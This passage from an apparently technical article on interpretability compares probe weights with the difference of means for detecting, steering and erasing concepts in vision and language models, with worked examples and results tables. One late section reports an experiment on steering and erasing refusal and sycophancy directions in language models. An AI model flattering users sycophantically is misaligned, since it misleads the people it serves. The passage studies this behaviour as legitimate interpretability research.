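| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |

The probe trained on outlines had the lowest ordinary accuracy but did best on all three alignment measures, so choosing a probe by accuracy would have missed the best-aligned one. This agrees with the same study's probes that detected objects absent from their training images. All the hard accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the drop may come from the edited images looking unnatural, since the fitting data contains nothing like objects on random backgrounds.

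The difference of means did slightly worse than logistic regression on every measure. This result and those of Pahde and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies measure different things. In ordinary photographs, cars appear with roads and boats with water, and the difference of means includes these backgrounds in full. A logistic probe can give them less weight if the object itself predicts the label well. In Pahde and colleagues' pairs, both images have the same background, so it largely cancels out of the reference direction.

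More data also helped the logistic probes, but the accuracy of the difference of means stayed flat. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that rare counterexamples, such as a horse on a beach, have little effect on an average, whereas a classifier can use them to rely less on grass.

Augmentation robustness is a weak test of direction because a probe can score well by being insensitive to augmentation, even if it doesn't respond to the concept. This layer of ResNet50 has about 100,000 activation entries for images of the usual size. In that many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change in the activation, so it would score about 0.997, higher than all three probes in the table.

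The study also found that the logistic weights and the difference of means had almost identical directions with 10 training examples but clearly different ones with 50. They agreed more closely in the smaller sample even though random error is larger there. When there are very few examples in so many dimensions, their noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the widest-margin direction gives every example about the same influence, as the difference of means does. Both vectors contain the same random error, so their close agreement in a small sample is not evidence that either points along v.

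### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment can separate noise cancellation from random error and penalties if the encoding direction is known. One way is to collect real activations from a trained network, assign each a random label y, and add yv for a chosen vector v. The noise is then real, the encoding direction is v, and other features correlate with the label only by chance. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did something similar when they added an artificial signal to brain recordings.

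The experimenter can estimate the noise covariance S from a large set of the original activations, and so compute the theory's prediction, S⁻¹v, before fitting any probe. The choice of v matters because real concepts may lie along directions with unusually high or low noise, so the experiment should use several vectors, including random directions and average paired differences from inserted concepts.

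To measure random error, the experimenter would fit many probes to separate samples of the same size. Let r be the typical cosine between two of these probes. Averaging all the weight vectors removes most of the random error, and the angles are related by

cosine of one probe with v ≈ √r × (cosine of the average weights with v)

For example, if single probes have a cosine of 0.30 with v and a cosine of r = 0.25 with each other, the average weights have a cosine of 0.60 with v. As the samples grow, r should approach 1. Any angle with v that remains at very large sample sizes is not random error.

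Averaging the probes' weights doesn't remove the effect of a penalty, because the penalty shifts every probe's weights in the same way. Repeating the procedure with several penalty strengths, including none, would show how far the average weights move away from S⁻¹v as the penalty grows.

Adding noise with a known covariance would then test whether noise cancellation causes the remaining angle. Suppose the experimenter adds noise with variance h along a direction f of length 1. With unlimited data and no penalty, the weights change from S⁻¹v to a multiple of

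S⁻¹v − k S⁻¹f, where k = h(f·S⁻¹v) / (1 + h(f·S⁻¹f))

However strong the noise is, it should not change the direction of the weights if f is perpendicular to the original weights (f·S⁻¹v = 0). Otherwise, the direction should generally change, even if f is perpendicular to v.

In the two-coordinate example, the best weights, (1, −0.8), are 38.7 degrees from v = (1, 0). Adding noise along (0.8, 1) doesn't change the direction of the weights, even though this noise overlaps with v, because the probe already ignores variation along (0.8, 1). Adding noise of variance 1 along (0, 1) turns the weights to (1, −0.4), 21.8 degrees from v, even though this noise is perpendicular to v. The difference of means should stay the same in both cases, apart from random error. If the weights of real probes followed these predictions, that would be direct evidence that the probes cancel noise.

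A second stage could insert concepts into the inputs, since a vector added to activations may not behave like something the network learned. Fitting the probes on one set of images and computing the paired differences on another would keep the two estimates from sharing random error. Reporting the length of m would show how high any direction could score. Reporting the angles in both original and standardised units would show how much of each angle comes from scale alone.

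## Which direction to use for detecting, steering and erasing

The readout direction S⁻¹v is best for detection when the noise is stable, because a detector only has to separate the two groups. For steering, the encoding direction v is better because steering should reproduce the change that the concept causes. Erasure requires removing something along v, and the method that does this with the smallest edit uses S⁻¹v to calculate how much to remove.

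### Detecting

A detector needs a high AUROC. With stable Gaussian noise, S⁻¹v gives the highest AUROC of any direction, even when it points far from v. Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other purposes but accept that classifier weights may be better for deciding whether a concept is present. Their example is a concept bottleneck model, which converts activations into concept scores and fits a linear classifier to them.

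S⁻¹v doesn't always have an advantage in practice, because it has to be estimated from a finite sample. In one benchmark on two Gemma-2 models, the difference of means was among the best detectors.

### Steering

Steering should make the network behave as if the concept had changed. Under the model x = yv + e, changing the label y from −1 to +1 while keeping e fixed turns x into x + 2v. The right vector to add is therefore 2v, whatever the noise covariance S is.

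Adding the readout direction also changes other features. In the earlier example, a strong interfering feature, such as a statement's length, has a direction f whose overlap with v is 0.5. The readout direction is then close to v − 0.5f, so adding it raises the concept by one unit but lowers the length feature by half a unit.

If a later layer measures length by taking the dot product with f, adding v raises the result by 0.5, while adding v − 0.5f leaves it unchanged. But the same increase occurs whenever the network processes a true statement, so training has presumably adapted later layers to it. An activation shifted by v − 0.5f, however, may not resemble anything that occurred in training.

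Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, and each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector is used to measure how active the feature is, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the activation. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify its direction.

### Steering truth in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared steering vectors by trying to make LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true and vice versa. Each prompt contained two labelled statements about the meanings of Spanish words, then a third statement and the words "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if that statement was false, and subtracted the direction if it was true. They then measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

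In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it did true statements, or the reverse.

| Fitting data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
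| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller than" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
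| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Across the four sets of true and false statements, the difference of means had an average effect of 0.72 on the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.24 for logistic regression. On the 70-billion-parameter model the gap was much smaller, 0.83 against 0.79. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy didn't predict which vectors would steer well.

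Part of the gap may come from the vectors' lengths. The researchers scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. If a probe's weights are at an angle θ to the difference of means, the scaled vector is cos θ times as long as the difference of means and moves activations cos²θ times as far in that direction. At 60 degrees, it moves them a quarter as far. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the gap remains.

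The last two rows use text unrelated to facts, ending in either the model's most likely next word or its hundredth most likely. The difference of means from this text classified truth poorly, yet it steered the 13B model about as well as some truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability correlate strongly on the Spanish statements. A vector can therefore change how a model labels true and false statements without being a direction for truth.

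Prompting may change behaviour more effectively than even a well-chosen vector. In the same Gemma-2 benchmark, it worked better than every other steering method tested.

### The worst case for an additive edit

EleutherAI argues that the difference of means is worst-case optimal for additive edits to a binary concept. In one version of the argument, it assumes that later layers extract the concept from the activation x through a linear score r·x + c. The vector r is unknown, but the score is assumed to predict the label better than a constant does under a convex loss such as logistic loss.

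If δ is the positives' mean activation minus the negatives', then r·δ must be positive. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation with its group's mean can't increase the average loss. So if the positives' mean score were no higher than the negatives', some constant score would do at least as well as the probe, which contradicts the assumption that the probe does better than any constant.

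Adding δ therefore raises every such score. Only positive multiples of δ are guaranteed to do this. For any other vector u, some readout r has r·δ > 0 but r·u < 0, and a small enough multiple of r still beats a constant under logistic loss. In the two-coordinate example, a readout with weights (1, 2) classifies 64% of examples correctly, but adding the fitted direction (1, −0.8) lowers its score by 0.6 instead of raising it.

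The guarantee covers only linear readouts and only the direction of the change, and it doesn't limit side effects on other features. It is also pessimistic, because it includes readouts that barely beat a constant, and a trained network's readout of the concept may be much better. If another feature correlates with the label, a score that depends only on that feature also satisfies the assumption, so the guarantee doesn't show that adding δ changes the concept itself.

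### Why projecting out a probe leaves information

Linear erasure aims to edit activations so that no linear predictor can do better than a constant. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that, for convex losses, this happens if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The Jensen argument above shows that equal means are sufficient. They are also necessary, because if the means differ, a small weight vector along δ lowers the logistic loss.

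Consider an edit that subtracts a multiple of a fixed vector a. Let g be the vector that determines the multiple, and put the origin at the overall mean:

x′ = x − (g·x)a

The difference of means changes in the same way, from δ to

δ′ = δ − (g·δ)a

This is zero only if a is parallel to δ. So the edit must act along the encoding direction, but g can be any vector with g·δ ≠ 0, as long as a has the right length.

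Projecting out a probe's weights uses the unit readout direction for both a and g. If this direction is at an angle θ to δ, the projection shrinks the difference of means to sin θ times its original length. In the two-coordinate example, the angle is 38.7 degrees, so 62% of the difference remains. A probe refitted to the edited activations is right 68% of the time, down from 95.2% but still well above chance. For the two language models with median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 between weights and pattern, about 95% and 97% of the difference would remain.

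One response is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a classifier, projects out its weights and repeats. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, a language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but classifiers could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

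### How LEACE uses both directions

An orthogonal projection along δ also makes the means equal, but it uses δ to measure how much to remove. LEACE removes along δ too, and it picks g to keep the edit small. If g is scaled so that g·δ = 1, then a = δ and the average squared change is

(g·Cg)|δ|²

where C is the total covariance matrix. Minimising g·Cg while g·δ stays fixed is the same problem as finding the probe with the least output variance, so g is proportional to C⁻¹δ, the least-squares readout direction. In effect, a probe estimates how much of the concept is present, and LEACE subtracts that amount along the encoding direction. Giving some activation entries more importance changes only the factor |δ|², so the same g remains best.

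The earlier positive example has noise (−1.3, −1.5) and activation (−0.3, −1.5). Orthogonal projection along v = (1, 0) replaces the first entry with 0, giving (0, −1.5). LEACE uses the readout direction (1, −0.8) to estimate the concept's contribution as 0.9, then subtracts 0.9v. This gives (−1.2, −1.5), which is almost exactly the noise. Over all examples, the average squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for orthogonal projection.

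If the label is available during the edit, no estimate is needed. EleutherAI gives a formula for this case that uses the label to shift each group's mean to the overall mean. In the example, this lowers the average squared change to 1.

The smaller edit matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, which also equalises the means but doesn't adjust for correlations between entries, raised it to 3.24. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Using only SAL would have made the model seem much more dependent on part-of-speech information than the LEACE result suggests.

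### What equal means do not guarantee

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have a high AUROC even when the two classes have equal means, because AUROC depends on how the score ranks examples, not on a convex loss. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while positives score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes have a mean score of 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. Logistic regression wouldn't find this score, because its best weights are zero when the means are equal.

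Overall means can also be equal when the means within subgroups differ. If a concept raises an activation entry by 1 in half the contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the effects cancel in the overall mean. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore considers a separate constraint within each class of the main task.

A result from Belrose and colleagues may reflect this problem. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often the classifier was right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. Different gender directions within professions could explain this increase, but so could other correlations between gender and profession.

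### Testing whether a network responds to a concept

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures whether a concept affects a network's output. It takes the dot product of a concept direction and the output's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each activation entry. The TCAV score is the share of examples containing the concept for which this product is positive. A score near 0.5 suggests the concept has little influence.

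Measuring sensitivity along a tilted direction can suggest an influence that doesn't exist or miss one that does. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the output's gradient is (0, 1). Changing the concept then has no effect on the output, but the sensitivity along the readout direction (1, −0.8) is −0.8. If the gradient is (0.8, 1), increasing the concept raises the output, but the sensitivity along the same readout direction is zero.

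Pahde and colleagues found the first kind of error in a simulation where the output did not depend on the concept. The difference of means gave a sensitivity of zero at every noise angle, while the sensitivity from a support vector machine varied with the angle.

They then ran the test on the computer-drawn birds. An accurate network has to use each bird's class-defining part, so TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. With the difference of means, the distance from 0.5 reached its maximum, which is also 0.5, on all three networks in the main comparison. Classifier weights did as well on ResNet18 but not consistently on VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. For some wing images in VGG16, noise elsewhere in the image outweighed the wing's positive contribution and made the total negative.

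### Training a network to ignore a shortcut

The direction also matters when someone fine-tunes a network to stop using a concept. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had learned to rely on image brightness or a printed timestamp, penalising the squared dot product between the gradient and the concept direction. The table shows accuracy on test images that all contain the shortcut. The "best classifier" column gives the highest accuracy among lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and the support vector machine.

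| Network and shortcut | No correction | Best classifier weights | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
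| Vision transformer, timestamp | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The difference of means was clearly better for the timestamp in VGG16. Its other leads were five points or less, and it had no clear advantage on the vision transformer. With a natural shortcut, plasters in photographs of skin, all the methods gave similar accuracies. At least two of the networks barely relied on the plasters to begin with, so there was little to correct.

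The right target is v because an output r·x is independent of the concept only if r·v = 0. A penalty on the readout direction w pushes r·w towards zero instead, so r·v can still be nonzero.

### Between the probe and the difference of means

Continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990, connects the two directions. For a weight vector w of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between its score and the label, and let V be the variance of the score. The method maximises

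R² · V^γ

where γ sets how much variance counts relative to predictivity. At γ = 0 only predictivity matters, and the answer is the least-squares direction. At γ = 1 the product is proportional to (w·δ)², which is largest along the difference of means. As γ grows further, the answer approaches the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for γ between 0 and 1, the solution is a ridge probe with penalty γV/(1 − γ). As γ rises from 0 to 1, the solution therefore moves from the least-squares probe to the difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, the direction starts 38.7 degrees from v, reaches v at γ = 1 and then moves as much as 29 degrees to the other side of v.

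Fel and colleagues tested these directions on Waterbirds, a set of images that combine birds with backgrounds. In their training images, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land, so a classifier could use the background instead of the bird. They trained classifiers on fixed activations from DINOv2 and penalised reliance on a background direction. They judged each direction by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

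The least-squares end did worst, with worst-group accuracies of about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, both lower than with a logistic probe's direction. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell as the direction turned towards the principal component. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better than with the difference of means, while the linear one did no better. The difference of means is therefore a good choice here, though not the only good one.

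Fel and colleagues suggest that the least-squares direction puts the penalty on low-variance parts of the activation, so the classifier can still use the background in the parts that vary most. Random error may also have contributed, because the researchers estimated the directions from 512 validation images of 256 birds, which is a small sample for inverting the covariance matrix of activations with 384 entries.

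### Detection, steering and removal in the same models

In June 2026, an independent researcher compared the difference of means with logistic regression for all three uses, testing language models on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Detection worked on held-out data, with a reported AUROC of at least 0.91, and every vector could steer the models. Erasing the same directions by projecting them out of the activations gave mixed results.

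| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Worked | Worked |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Failed: behaviour rose by 3 points | Worked |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Worked | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The erasure theorem applies only while the data keep the same correlations, so the failures of the difference of means don't contradict it. In the earlier 200-example dataset with a correlated feature, the difference of means was (2, 1.2) instead of (2, 0). Projecting it out makes the group means equal in that dataset. But it leaves 51% of the shift that the concept causes by itself, so the group means differ again once the other feature no longer accompanies the concept.

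The experimenter also blames correlated features. When the experimenter removed the direction of greatest within-class variation and recomputed the difference of means, the 3-point rise on Gemma-2 became a 17-point fall. The success of the logistic direction on Gemma-2 is also consistent with the theory, because projecting out a probe's weights can change behaviour if later layers happen to use the component along those weights, even though linear information about the concept remains.

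The experiment covered only four model families and two behaviours. The write-up lists an AUROC of 0.49 for the difference of means on Mistral, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every detector worked. Its rule for choosing between the ordinary and the adjusted difference of means was right in all 22 test cases, but the experimenter had used those same cases to choose the rule's threshold. Later layers might also rebuild a signal after it is removed.

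### Why encoding does not prove use

Even a perfect estimate of v can't show that later layers use the concept, because estimating v doesn't involve the network's output. If the output is r·x, changing the concept changes the output by 2r·v, which is zero whenever r is perpendicular to v, no matter how strongly the activations encode the concept.

In BERT, the layer where a probe reads information best can differ from the layer where the model's predictions depend on it most. Linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. When Belrose and colleagues erased this information from one layer at a time, the model's word predictions changed only mildly up to layer 8 and worsened most at layer 11.

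*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next word. Removing the features that mattered only for the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word on any prompt. Removing those that mattered only for the next word changed it on every prompt but lowered the probe's average score only to 101.8.

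This separation is partly built into the method, because the researchers chose the probe-only features for not contributing to the next word. Removing the features that contributed to both the probe and the next word changed the next word in 38% of cases for toxicity and 67% for truthfulness. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the next word in 25% of cases. A concept could also influence later words, which the test didn't measure.

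Successful steering is stronger evidence than a good probe, since it shows that the output responds to movement along v. It still doesn't show that ordinary variation in the concept drives the output, because a steering vector can push activations further than they normally go or include a correlated feature that the network does use. A removal test on natural inputs is evidence that the network ordinarily uses the concept if it changes the output more than removing a random direction does.
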